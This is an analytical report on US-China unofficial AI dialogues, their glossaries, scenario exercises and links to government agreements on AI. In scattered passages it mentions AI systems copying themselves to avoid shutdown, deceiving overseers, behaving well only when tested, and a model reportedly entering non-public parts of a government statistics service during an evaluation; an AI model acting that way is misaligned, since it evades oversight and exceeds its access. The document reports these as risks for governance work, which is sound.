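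Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, leads the American team. The Chinese team has included two retired senior colonels, a scholar of military law, an engineer who studies how people work with computers, and several specialists in international relations. CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names them and adds that a few important members prefer to stay anonymous. Xiao says the wider pool has nearly 30 experts in China and more than 20 in the United States, though not all attend every round.

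Both institutions invite official observers and send summary reports to their governments. As in Moscow in 1967, this gives ideas a way to reach officials but may make participants more careful about what they say. An article on the website China-US Focus complains that most people in unofficial AI dialogues come from foreign policy and the military, and that few are technical experts or work in the industry.

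### Comparing definitions

Before the early rounds, each team sent the other memos on how it understood the main topics. Meserole thinks the most useful ones were about how AI systems fail. If American officials believe the Chinese don't know that military AI can fail, they will expect China to deploy it carelessly and may cut corners to keep up. The memos showed that the other team understood the problem, and Meserole thinks they helped him and his colleagues answer people who wanted to rush unfinished systems into service.

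This is close to the worked example's condition that each state must know the other accepts the danger. But the memos showed only what the experts understood. An American general could accept that Xiao's colleagues know how AI fails and still doubt that Chinese commanders do.

The two sides also found that they used the same words differently. Shanahan, who joined another US-China dialogue on military AI around 2020, told DefenseScoop that the participants misunderstood each other about autonomous weapons until both sides wrote down their definitions (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*). In the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, the Chinese proposed 64 terms for a glossary and the Americans proposed 42, and 25 terms were on both lists. In September 2023 the two teams were planning to publish a joint glossary, according to CISS (2023).

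The two teams eventually published separate glossaries. Brookings published the American one, *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, on 30 August 2024, with links to its Chinese counterparts. Its contributors took most of the military definitions from US government documents. At the Munich round in February 2025, the teams exchanged 20 more terms about AI risk and each defined nine of them, according to CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

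Separate glossaries can reveal disagreements that a vague shared definition would hide. Dong Ting, a CISS researcher who worked on the terms, says the purpose was to learn why the two sides define them differently. When they discussed "meaningful human control" of weapons, for example, they also compared their security cultures and how each saw the risks.

Their definitions of "loss of control" show why this can matter. The Americans define it as people being unable to direct or oversee an AI system, perhaps because it deceives them or improves itself. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reports that Chinese writing had no established definition of the term as applied to AI, so CISS's researchers worked from the ordinary meaning of "control". They describe two dimensions: the system stops following its rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability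 to manage it.

Suppose a drone ignores its programmed route but its operators can still switch it off. This could count as loss of control on the first Chinese dimension, but it probably wouldn't under the American definition. If the two governments promised to report loss-of-control incidents to each other, one might report the drone and the other might not, and each could then suspect the other of exaggerating or hiding something.

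In January 2026, Brookings added one term to its glossary, apparently "loss of control", which the teams had discussed in Dubai two months earlier. This makes the glossaries some of the best evidence that the dialogue produces knowledge. They make it easier to understand a rival, but a state that planned to exploit an agreement could also publish an honest glossary.

### From weapons accidents to loss of control

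The teams began using scenarios because there were few real cases of military AI to discuss. Xiao and Zhu list hypothetical cases involving lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space and the deep ocean, and large AI models that advise commanders in battle. In 2024 the two sides agreed to set up a working group on scenarios. The group was to develop rules for using AI weapons and publish principles for designing scenario exercises.

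Jacquelyn Schneider, whose research at the Hoover Institution compared human experts with language models in a crisis game, wrote many of the scenarios. She told the Brookings discussion that the first ones were simple hypothetical cases, meant to get people away from their prepared positions. Sometimes the Americans chose the scenario and sometimes the Chinese did. Schneider says their different choices showed what each side considered most dangerous.

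When the teams met in person, she sometimes put Americans and Chinese on the same team to deal with an accident that might escalate. She avoided saying which country's system had failed. Unlike in the Bahrain simulations, nobody on a mixed team has to play the enemy, so participants can concentrate on preventing an outcome that neither country wants.

But mixed teams lose the chance to compare how each side read the same move, which is what made Bahrain informative. An American and a Chinese participant who plan a response together may never find out that their governments would have interpreted the accident differently. A designer who wants a game to bring out shared dangers will also tend to find some. Schneider acknowledged that her account was optimistic and said the exercises had exposed disagreements and misperceptions too, but she didn't describe any.

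Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cybersecurity, said the games helped him understand how a conflict involving AI might develop. He said AI could give commanders better information sooner, but could also create uncertainty that leads to escalation. He recalled that almost everyone stressed the need to keep people in control. This is direct testimony that a Chinese participant learned about the technology, but he did not say that he trusted the United States more.

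The Dubai round of November 2025 was mainly about sorting AI risks into tiers, so that governments can take stronger measures against more serious dangers. For example, a system that gives a soldier a wrong answer might belong in a low tier, while a system that copies itself to avoid being switched off might belong in a high tier. The experts used particular cases to discuss which measures would suit each risk. They also discussed AI and nuclear weapons, and worked through the two exercises on non-state actors and inconsistent AI systems described at the start.

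CISS reports that the round improved mutual understanding of terms related to loss of control. Its public account doesn't include the text of the scenarios or the participants' decisions, so an outsider can't tell whether the two sides agreed on when inconsistent behaviour is a harmless fault and when it is a warning.

A paper by four members of the dialogue explains why ranking the risks is difficult. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, proposes three ways to decide which possible military crises deserve attention first:

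- multiply the probability of each crisis by the seriousness of its effects
- count the foreseeable scenarios in which each kind of AI system could cause a crisis
- start with the systems that are closest to military use

There is no accepted way to estimate the probabilities, and nobody can foresee every scenario. Sun Chenghao of CISS replies that the third method is the most practical but could miss an immature technology that suddenly enters use. He suggests also monitoring newer systems. Kahl points out that it is hard to tell from outside whether a drone or satellite uses AI, so an agreement limiting such uses would be hard to check. He recommends starting with steps that neither side would regret, such as a shared list of failure types and advance notice of exercises with drone swarms.

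The paper is an American proposal with one American and two Chinese replies, so it reveals differences as the glossaries do. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) also pairs an American perspective with a Chinese one. Publishing views side by side is easier than negotiating a common text, but it doesn't show what the contributors could have agreed on.

More than 40 people attended the next round in Munich on 11 and 12 February 2026. CISS (2026) reports that they returned to the definition of loss of control, the ranking of risks and misuse by non-state actors. They also discussed alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and AI's effects on nuclear and biological security. CISS mentions no scenario exercise this time.

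The teams began in 2019 with subjects such as how autonomous weapons identify targets and whether they can comply with the laws of war. By 2026 they were spending much of their time on dangers that could come from either country's laboratories or from terrorists. The change makes common interests easier to find, since neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons. But it also makes the later rounds a weaker test of whether dialogue can help with the military questions that most divide the two countries.

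### The algorithm that killed a pilot

DefenseScoop describes a more pointed exercise from an unofficial dialogue. In the scenario, a weapon belonging to one of two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, hits the other's plane and kills the pilot. The first country then tries to prove that it did not intend the strike and that an algorithm made a mistake.

The participants soon realised that countries as hostile as the United States and China would not believe each other if one blamed an algorithm for an attack. A government that had ordered the attack would say the same thing, so the statement alone could not show that the attack was unintended. To be believed, the country would already need to have done a great deal to set safety standards and be open about how it prepared its weapons.

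A former senior American official, speaking anonymously, said the exercise was meant to show that broad principles were not enough. The official thought Chinese participants preferred to start with such principles. But even if both countries had promised to keep their weapons under human control, the pilot's government could not tell from the promise alone whether the other country had broken it when the pilot was killed.

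The official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", who realised they would have to discuss details. This is the clearest public report of an exercise changing participants' minds about AI, but it is an American's account of what the Chinese learned, and the article quotes none of them. The lesson also suited the American side. Schneider said in 2025 that the United States had already published policies on military AI and was still waiting for similar public statements from China, so moving from principles to details would have required more of the Chinese.

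Before leaving for a meeting in Thailand in May 2024, the official described the role-play as something the group had already done, so it took place at an earlier session. DefenseScoop doesn't name the organiser, but several details suggest it was not the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue. The article traces the group's interest in AI to around 2018, the year before that dialogue began. In Thailand, the Americans hoped to finish a set of standards for testing military AI.

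CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024) summarises a white paper that fits this description. American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed the white paper in December 2024 after nearly two years of track two talks. The organisation INHR published the full text, so it is the likeliest organiser of the Thailand meeting. The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue may have hosted an earlier stage. Shanahan recalled that the group was working on a code of conduct for autonomous weapons when he joined, and the Centre's *Code of Conduct for AI-enabled military systems* came from a two-year consultation among Chinese, American and other experts.

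Several of the white paper's 22 recommended practices would help the country whose weapon had killed the pilot. The paper recommends that militaries test AI in conditions close to those of real use, identify possible catastrophic errors in advance, and publish some of their testing methods. It also recommends that governments consider standards for investigating serious incidents and correcting the cause. The former official had explained that such standards are needed because neither China nor the United States would let the other investigate its accident, so each needs another reason to believe that a faulty weapon will stay out of service until it is fixed.

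The same official recalled that, in a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested a safety level of 75 percent. When the Americans asked about the other 25 percent, he wondered whether that meant "one dead American". He may have been joking. The participants then agreed on 22 practices, so they evidently didn't need to like everything they heard to reach agreement.

### Other channels

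Several other groups bring Chinese and Western experts together to discuss AI. They differ in who attends and in how closely their work resembles a joint futures exercise.

| Channel | Who takes part | Main activity | Public result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brookings-Tsinghua | Security scholars, former officials and officers, some technical experts | Scenarios and comparison of terms | Separate glossaries and paired essays |
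| Talks on weapons testing | Academics and former officials from the United States, China and elsewhere | Role-plays and drafting | 22 agreed practices |
| International Dialogues on AI Safety | Leading computer scientists and governance experts | Discussion and drafting | Short joint statements |
| Singapore Consensus | More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including AI companies | Setting research priorities | Research agendas in 2025 and 2026 |
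| China-Europe dialogue | Think tanks, universities, companies and international organisations | Two scenario cases | A summary with proposals |
| Visit of spring 2026 | Three American researchers and their Chinese counterparts | Presentations and private meetings | The visitors' own account |

The International Dialogues on AI Safety began in England in October 2023. The conveners were the scientists Yoshua Bengio of Canada, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, the participants signed a statement of "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, no system should be able to copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help. The signatories were authorities on the technology, but they agreed partly because many of them were already worried about it. Their statement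 is therefore better evidence that they shared concerns than that the dialogues changed anyone's mind.

The same four scientists sit on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, which Singapore organised through meetings in April 2025 and May 2026. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) set out the second version. Its contributors include people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance, so the complaint that such dialogues leave out the industry does not apply to it.

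The 2025 version covered assessing risks, developing safer systems and controlling them after release. The 2026 version added a fourth area, preparing society for failures and misuse, because incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. It also gave more attention to AI systems that can tell when people are testing them, since they might behave well only during the test.

Bengio and colleagues argue that rivals can agree on this kind of agenda because they can share much of the research without losing much competitive advantage. That is probably why the list could be so long. The participants agreed on what to study and didn't have to say what a company or government should give up. Still, the text shows that people who work for competing Chinese and American companies recognise many of the same technical problems.

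CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue held four China-Europe meetings in 2024 and 2025, and have since held a fifth. CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes* (2026) describes two scenarios from the first four. In one, a military's AI advisory system misidentifies a civilian ship, and the countries involved have no standard way to contact each other. In the other, an AI weapon causes unintended harm in a land conflict. Participants discussed whether the designers, the operators or their superiors are responsible.

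The participants concluded that militaries should slow down AI-assisted decisions at critical moments to give people time to think, and they wanted countries to share information about incidents promptly. They also recommended inviting defence and foreign ministry officials to future talks as observers, as the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue already does. Europe is not China's main military rival, so these talks may be better evidence of which technical subjects are easy to discuss than of how to reduce fear between Washington and Beijing.

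The spring 2026 visit was shorter and narrower in purpose. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe arriving in Shanghai on 22 April and leaving Beijing six days later. They spoke at two conferences about loss of control. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, argued for restraint using Western and Confucian ideas, and Karson Elmgren explained technical ways to monitor AI systems. Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent who had served on the National Security Council staff, presented a method from intelligence work in which analysts decide in advance which signs would precede a disaster and then watch for them.

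They came home convinced there was a basis for structured dialogue. But they had gone to make that case, and their account quotes none of the Chinese experts they met. Kelly's method might still be a good subject for a joint exercise, because each side could write its own list of warning signs before seeing the other's.

Other dialogues cover AI among several subjects. In October 2025, Chinese and American participants in a dialogue on the digital economy agreed on recommendations for both governments. The recommendations appear in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

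The dialogues also share people. Meserole is on the Singapore steering committee, and Elmgren and a member of the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue contributed to the 2026 text. This overlap could help build the kind of epistemic community that Haas and Adler described. It also means that similar conclusions from different dialogues are not entirely independent.

### What participants say has changed

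Nobody appears to have published measurements of participants' views before and after any of these dialogues, or compared participants with similar experts who did not attend. The evidence on whether the dialogues changed minds comes from what participants say about themselves and each other.

Participants are most confident about the dialogues' effect on personal relationships. In 2025 Xiao said that the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue had achieved its original aims and built understanding and trust "among our experts". Meserole partly credited dinners, private conversations and the teams' decision to publish nothing for the first few years. He thought the friendships formed in person helped the teams when the pandemic forced them to meet online. Xiao added that tension between the governments had limited the teams' progress and that new sanctions made the talks harder.

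Several participants also describe a growing sense of shared danger. Shanahan told NPR in September 2026 that Chinese participants see their country as an underdog in AI, but that for the first time he was hearing them say the subject was too important not to discuss. Samm Sacks, an American expert on Chinese technology who attended several dialogues in Shanghai and Beijing that summer, noticed a sense of "shared vulnerability". Xiao has observed that many experts on both sides have similar worries, whatever their politics.

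These reports are weaker evidence than they first appear. Shanahan describes a greater willingness to talk, which could come from fear of AI, fear of falling behind or both. Sacks said the meetings had reinforced her view that the two countries have a lot in common on AI, so she seems to have held it already. Xiao describes agreement between the two sides but doesn't say that the dialogue caused it.

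None of the three says that the other government has become more trustworthy, which is consistent with Edelman's statement that the dialogue rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust. He told Brookings that he was impressed to hear from Beijing that technology was moving faster than even the Chinese government could keep up with.

Xiao has put more weight on trust. In her reply to Sisson, she called rebuilding "basic mutual trust" the only viable way forward for confidence-building measures on AI. She and Edelman may disagree less than it seems, because he was explaining why people keep taking part in the dialogues and she was discussing what governments would need for an agreement. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) also comes closer to his position, writing that the two countries may find it hard to become partners in AI but share a responsibility not to create a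 systemic danger together.

Scott Kennedy, a China specialist who takes part in a dialogue on economics that includes AI, is more cautious about what such talks can do. He told NPR that each side learns the other's views and likely reactions, and that the talks can gain time and prepare for official contact. But he said they need some support from both governments and could not fill the "vacuum" of leadership he saw. Knowing how a rival will probably react is useful even to someone who distrusts the other side, because it helps with competing as well as cooperating.

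Some disagreements lasted through years of meetings. In 2025 the American team still had the impression that Chinese colleagues were more doubtful about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people at most kinds of thinking. Dong Ting thought this came partly from different philosophical traditions and partly from Chinese start-ups' need to earn money quickly. Lu said the current technical approach would not lead to AGI, while Xiao said Chinese scientists argued fiercely about it among themselves.

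By June 2026, Lu was describing AGI in the collection by Xiao and colleagues as a political and economic issue of great strategic importance, though he still considered the route to it and the timing uncertain. His emphasis seems to have changed, but AI had improved so much in those 17 months that he might have written the same thing without attending another meeting.

The same problem affects all the testimony about growing concern. Experts who never attended a dialogue also had reason to become more worried between 2019 and 2026. Even Xi Jinping spoke in July 2026 of the need to keep improving measures against loss of control, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). As an invented example, suppose the share of participants who considered loss of control a serious danger rose from 40 to 70 percent, while the share among similar experts who did not attend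 rose from 40 to 65 percent. Every participant could truthfully report a large change, but the dialogue would account for at most about 5 of the 30 points.

The participants who speak publicly about the dialogues are also the ones who kept attending. Someone who concluded after two rounds that the other side was lying, or that the meetings were a waste of time, would probably have quit and would not be on a panel about the dialogue's achievements. Shanahan and his anonymous colleague do at least discuss the usual suspicions openly. The colleague assumed that every meeting included someone assigned to collect information on the Americans, and welcomed it, reasoning that a report through Chinese intelligence would get the Americans' ideas to Beijing faster.

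Better evidence may already exist in the organisers' files. The memos from the early rounds record what each team believed about AI failures before the two had talked much, and new memos on the same questions would show which beliefs had changed. Records of the scenarios each side proposed could show whether their fears have become more alike. Neither would prove that the dialogue caused the changes, but hindsight would distort both less easily than it distorts a participant's memory.

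## Whether the dialogues led to government commitments on AI

The experts in the unofficial dialogues could recommend limits and warnings, but only their governments could commit to them. American and Chinese leaders discussed AI at five summits between November 2023 and November 2026, and their officials held at least two rounds of talks on it.

### The official record

| Meeting | What came out of it | Kind of commitment |
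|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, November 2023 | Agreement to address the risks of advanced AI through government talks | Promise to meet |
| Geneva, May 2024 | Separate summaries and no joint statement | None |
| Lima, November 2024 | People should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Declaration |
| Beijing, May 2026 | A new government dialogue on AI, announced by China | Promise to meet |
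| Washington, September 2026 | A regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | Channels |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military action, according to the United States | Declaration, described by one side |

The Woodside agreement committed Presidents Biden and Xi to little more than a meeting, which took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Both delegations described the meeting politely afterwards but announced no joint project or rules, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The Chinese side, led by the foreign ministry's department for North America, seems to have seen the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which wanted to discuss particular risks.

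The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American controls on chip exports. They also disagreed about the role of the United Nations, which Beijing wants at the centre of any global rules. The governments talked of a second round, but none took place before Biden left office.

The official meeting in Geneva weakens the case that the unofficial dialogues had helped prepare for government talks. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had been meeting for more than four years, yet the officials did not agree even on the purpose of their own meeting. Either the experts' work had not reached them or it was not the help they needed. First official meetings often achieve little, though, and Geopolitechs considers it meaningful that the two sides met at all.

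Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called for care in developing military AI, without ruling out any specific use. The nuclear statement covers only the decision to fire, so either country could still use AI to interpret radar signals or to recommend a response when a president has ten minutes to decide.

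Official interest faded after Donald Trump returned to office in 2025, and most of the bargaining over AI concerned chips. He and Xi discussed AI's risks again in Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, before the White House had formally announced anything, the Chinese foreign ministry said they had agreed to start a government dialogue. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails but that it was hard to agree on them while competing. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two countries would work out a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

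Officials then discussed AI during trade talks in the United States on the weekend before Xi's September state visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

The White House announced the results of the summit late on 25 September. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House's description of a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". SI, or "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI in general, not only for systems far more capable than people. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026), the Chinese state news agency's report of the agreement,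 calls the technology AI throughout. The two versions otherwise differ only on timing. The governments would set up a channel for reporting incidents and hold another exchange, by November according to the White House and in November according to Xinhua.

### Two months later

Neither government said in September what counted as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other about one. On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. She told him to ask the responsible department, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

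Bessent still described the channel as a plan on 10 November. He expected the dialogue to cover human oversight and ways to assess advanced models before release (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). China's public summary of the agreement listed neither subject. A week later, the governments had not announced a date for the November exchange or said who would staff the channel (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*).

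Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but this was not the exchange between officials that they had promised. It is unclear from the public record whether officials held that exchange by the end of the month, or whether the channel has begun to work.

The two governments also described the Shenzhen meeting differently. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, but it does not mention an agreement about military decisions. China may accept Bessent's version and have chosen not to publish it, but until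 it publishes something similar, the evidence for the agreement is one American official's account of a private conversation.

Bessent's wording also varied, from "any military decisions" at one point to a "major military operation" at another. Letting a drone choose its own target in a small border clash would break the first promise but perhaps not the second. Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

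### Did years of dialogue make Lima possible?

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who joined the unofficial talks, told NPR that the Lima statement was "only possible" because of them. He had joined about four years earlier, and other experts had started before him, so the timing is consistent with his account.

But the promise did not originate in the dialogues. The United States committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy, to keep a human "in the loop" for decisions about using nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly invited China and Russia to do the same. The Lima sentence was therefore close to existing American policy, but this does not explain why Xi accepted it.

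He gave up very little by agreeing, because the Communist Party controls China's nuclear weapons closely and its leaders had no obvious wish to let a machine decide whether to use them. China could still use AI elsewhere in its nuclear forces, and the Americans could not inspect its command system to check whether it kept its word.

There is some evidence that Beijing still hesitated. At a conference in Seoul in September 2024, about 60 countries endorsed a document on military AI that included human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China attended but did not endorse the document, though it may have objected to one of the many other subjects covered. If Chinese officials had doubts about the nuclear point, they overcame them within two months, and a dialogue that had been running for years doesn't explain why they did so that quickly.

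Direct contact between the governments explains the Lima agreement better than the dialogues do. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had met the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, several times and had visited Beijing in August. Lima was also the last meeting between Xi and Biden before Biden left office, which gave both sides a reason to reach an agreement there.

The dialogues may still have helped by making the subject familiar. When the American proposal arrived, Chinese officials could ask colleagues who had discussed the subject with Americans for years what the words meant and whether they hid a trap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the statement had a 60 percent chance without the dialogues and a 75 percent chance with them. If the dialogues never prevented an agreement, they made the difference in one in five of the cases where a statement followed. For Shanahan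 to be right, the chance without them would have to be close to zero. That is hard to believe, because Washington had already made the promise in public and it required little of Beijing.

Chinese briefing notes from before November 2024 or drafts of the sentence could settle the matter, but neither government has published any.

### AI's place on the agenda in 2023

A participant in the unofficial dialogues similarly credits them with putting AI on the agenda at Woodside. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue began four years before the summit, so its organisers were ahead of the governments. But if the dialogue had been enough to interest the leaders, it might have done so at an earlier meeting. The leaders took up AI a year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which made the technology's recent progress obvious to people who did not follow AI policy.

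By then many governments were discussing AI. Xi announced a Chinese plan for governing it in October 2023, and Biden signed an executive order on it at the end of that month. Two days later Britain opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China both signed a declaration about the risks. Biden and Xi were therefore likely to discuss AI when they met two weeks later.

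Unofficial advice can also reach leaders without a dialogue. Henry Kissinger, who had joined the American scientists in Moscow in 1967, met Xi in Beijing in July 2023. That October, he and the political scientist Graham Allison published an article urging the American and Chinese governments to start talking about AI. Kissinger may have influenced the agenda as much as several specialist meetings did, though nobody outside the two leaders' offices can measure either effect.

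The wording of the Woodside agreement doesn't show whether the dialogues influenced it, because it contains no distinctive term, scenario or proposal that a researcher could trace to them. David Capie found that governments take up outside ideas in periods of change, which suggests a smaller role for the experts. ChatGPT created the demand for an AI policy, and the dialogues had already prepared some people and some material. That would help explain why the governments could name a subject for talks so quickly, but the Geneva talks suggest that they used little of the material.

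### What Sarah Beran's example shows

The resumption of military talks is a better-documented case, although it does not concern AI. Beijing had cut off the talks after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. American officials first raised the idea of resuming them at unofficial meetings, and Beran says they suggested at what level the talks might resume and what they might cover. Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside to restart the talks.

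Beran describes her own government's actions, so she has less reason than an organiser to exaggerate what the scholars achieved. She also describes specific ideas that passed between the unofficial meetings and official talks. But those ideas came from the officials themselves, and the unofficial meetings let them find out how the Chinese might react before they made an offer that Beijing could publicly refuse. Testing ideas this way did not require either side to think better of the other.

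Other events made an agreement easier. China's defence minister, Li Shangfu, was under American sanctions, which Beijing had cited as a reason for refusing to let him meet his American counterpart. China removed Li in October 2023, three weeks before the summit. Both governments also wanted to calm relations after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that February. They might well have resumed the talks without any unofficial discussions beforehand, perhaps after a few more weeks of disagreement over which officials should meet.

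The restored contacts have lasted. American and Chinese military officials held their annual meeting on crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 and discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). Beran's claim has an advantage over the other two because the result it describes is a working arrangement that officials have used repeatedly.

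### What explains the agreements of 2026?

The incident channel looks more like a product of the unofficial talks than anything in the earlier agreements does. The experts had spent years discussing hypothetical accidents, and participants in the China-Europe dialogue had recommended sharing information about incidents. But this resemblance is weak evidence that the talks led to the channel, because American officials could have taken the idea from the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963.

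The September announcement contained neither a definition of an incident nor a threshold for reporting one, which suggests that the governments did not draw heavily on the experts' work. These were the issues the governments found hardest, and the experts had already worked on similar ones. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had compared definitions of loss of control, and in Dubai they had tried to sort AI risks into tiers. Officials may still use the glossaries when they write the rules, but they had not visibly done so by the time of the Shenzhen summit.

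The official talks also went through people with fewer ties to the security dialogues. Diplomats and national security staff met in Geneva, whereas Bessent and Chinese trade negotiators prepared the 2026 agreement. The dialogues' reports may have reached the Treasury anyway, and at least one dialogue on the digital economy also covered AI. Bessent gave his November speech at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which runs several unofficial dialogues and has chosen Beran as its next president. So officials and dialogue participants do meet, but this is not evidence that the participants wrote the officials' policy.

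Some specialists close to these discussions seem to have been surprised by the outcome. On 25 September, hours before the White House announced a formal AI agreement, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit had ended without one. They knew of the planned incident line because American officials had mentioned it in public.

Alarm at new models explains much more. In the May interview announcing talks, Bessent said that Anthropic's Mythos model had been a sudden jump in capability and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google. He wanted to keep such systems from non-state actors, a danger that neither government could blame entirely on the other. Real incidents were also accumulating. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service during an internal training and evaluation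 exercise in June 2026. The company reported no evidence that the model had seen individual patients' records.

Officials can see why a warning line is useful by reading about such a case, without attending a tabletop exercise. An exercise might help them imagine how a foreign government would interpret the intrusion, but nobody has shown that Bessent or his Chinese counterparts learned this from one.

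The leaders had political reasons too. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Trump values his relationship with Xi and told him in Shenzhen that there would be no problem as long as the two of them were in charge. George Chen, a consultant, told Ng in an interview about farm trade that both sides might start with something easy to show results and build trust. A dialogue and a telephone line are similarly easy, because they let the two leaders announce progress on a frightening subject without slowing either country's companies.

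### The disputes that continued

Chip exports are the clearest example of a dispute that years of dialogue did not ease. In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation objected to the American controls, and the United States tightened them again on 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit. The new rules also restricted Chinese customers' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad, where they can rent computing power. Bessent said afterwards that the H200, a second-tier Nvidia chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

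Beran told NPR that both countries fear being held back and having AI used against them, which makes AI one of the hardest subjects to discuss. Better understanding would not be enough, because the two sides already understand each other fairly well on the controls and still disagree. American officials know that China resents the controls, and Chinese officials know that the Americans want to stay ahead.

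The dispute has spread to other countries. *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (曾, 2026) reports that Mao Ning criticised closed and exclusive groups and the drawing of ideological lines after the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine other countries. She also said that the Chinese and US governments were in contact about the coming summit. China was evidently still willing to discuss AI with the United States in the same week that it criticised the agreement.

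In the weeks before the September summit, the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of stealing American technology through *distillation*, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and threatened sanctions. Beijing in turn accused Washington of following a "Cold War playbook" to hold back Chinese AI.

That same month, American AI companies called for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced systems. NPR reports that the idea was poorly received in China, although Chinese experts had been telling Americans privately that they were increasingly worried about AI. The reaction is easy to understand, because a slowdown would preserve the American lead, so even a company that cared only about staying ahead would have had reason to propose one. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the proposal was not self-signalling. It also came from the country that was restricting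 China's supply of chips. An American company that slowed down first would have sent a much more credible signal, but it would have risked losing its lead to an American competitor.

It would be unfair to fault the dialogues for not settling these matters, since the security dialogues mostly dealt with accidents, terrorism and loss of control, and no scholar at Tsinghua or Brookings could lift an export control. But the pattern makes it harder to credit the dialogues for the agreements that did follow. The governments agreed where their interests overlapped and the promises required little of them, and they kept fighting where one side's gain was the other's loss. They would probably have done much the same if the experts had never met. A dialogue that led either government to accept a limit that required a significant sacrifice would be far stronger evidence of influence, but so far there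 is no such limit.

### Declarations, channels and limits

The ABM Treaty restricted large radars and missile sites that satellites could photograph. The United States and China have agreed to no comparable restrictions on AI. They have no shared limit on computing power, no list of banned experiments and no right to inspect each other's laboratories. Neither country can use satellites to determine whether the other's commanders made a decision themselves or approved a machine's recommendation.

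A declaration can still be useful, because officials at home can cite it when a colleague proposes to automate a dangerous task, and because it makes a breach more embarrassing if discovered. But a government that expected to break the Lima promise could have made it just as easily, so the promise should hardly have raised either side's trust in the other.

Officials can test a communication channel without inspections or revealing secrets, by sending a message at an agreed hour and timing the reply. A successful test shows that the equipment and staff work, but not that a government will answer in a crisis. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. At the September 2026 summit, the two governments agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News'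 *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This suggests that neither was satisfied with the existing arrangements.

The two countries also have to decide when to use the AI channel. Christopher LaRoche, a writer for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cited by EconoTimes, argues that they lack common criteria for reporting an incident and don't agree on how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks they might begin by exchanging non-sensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could slow even this.

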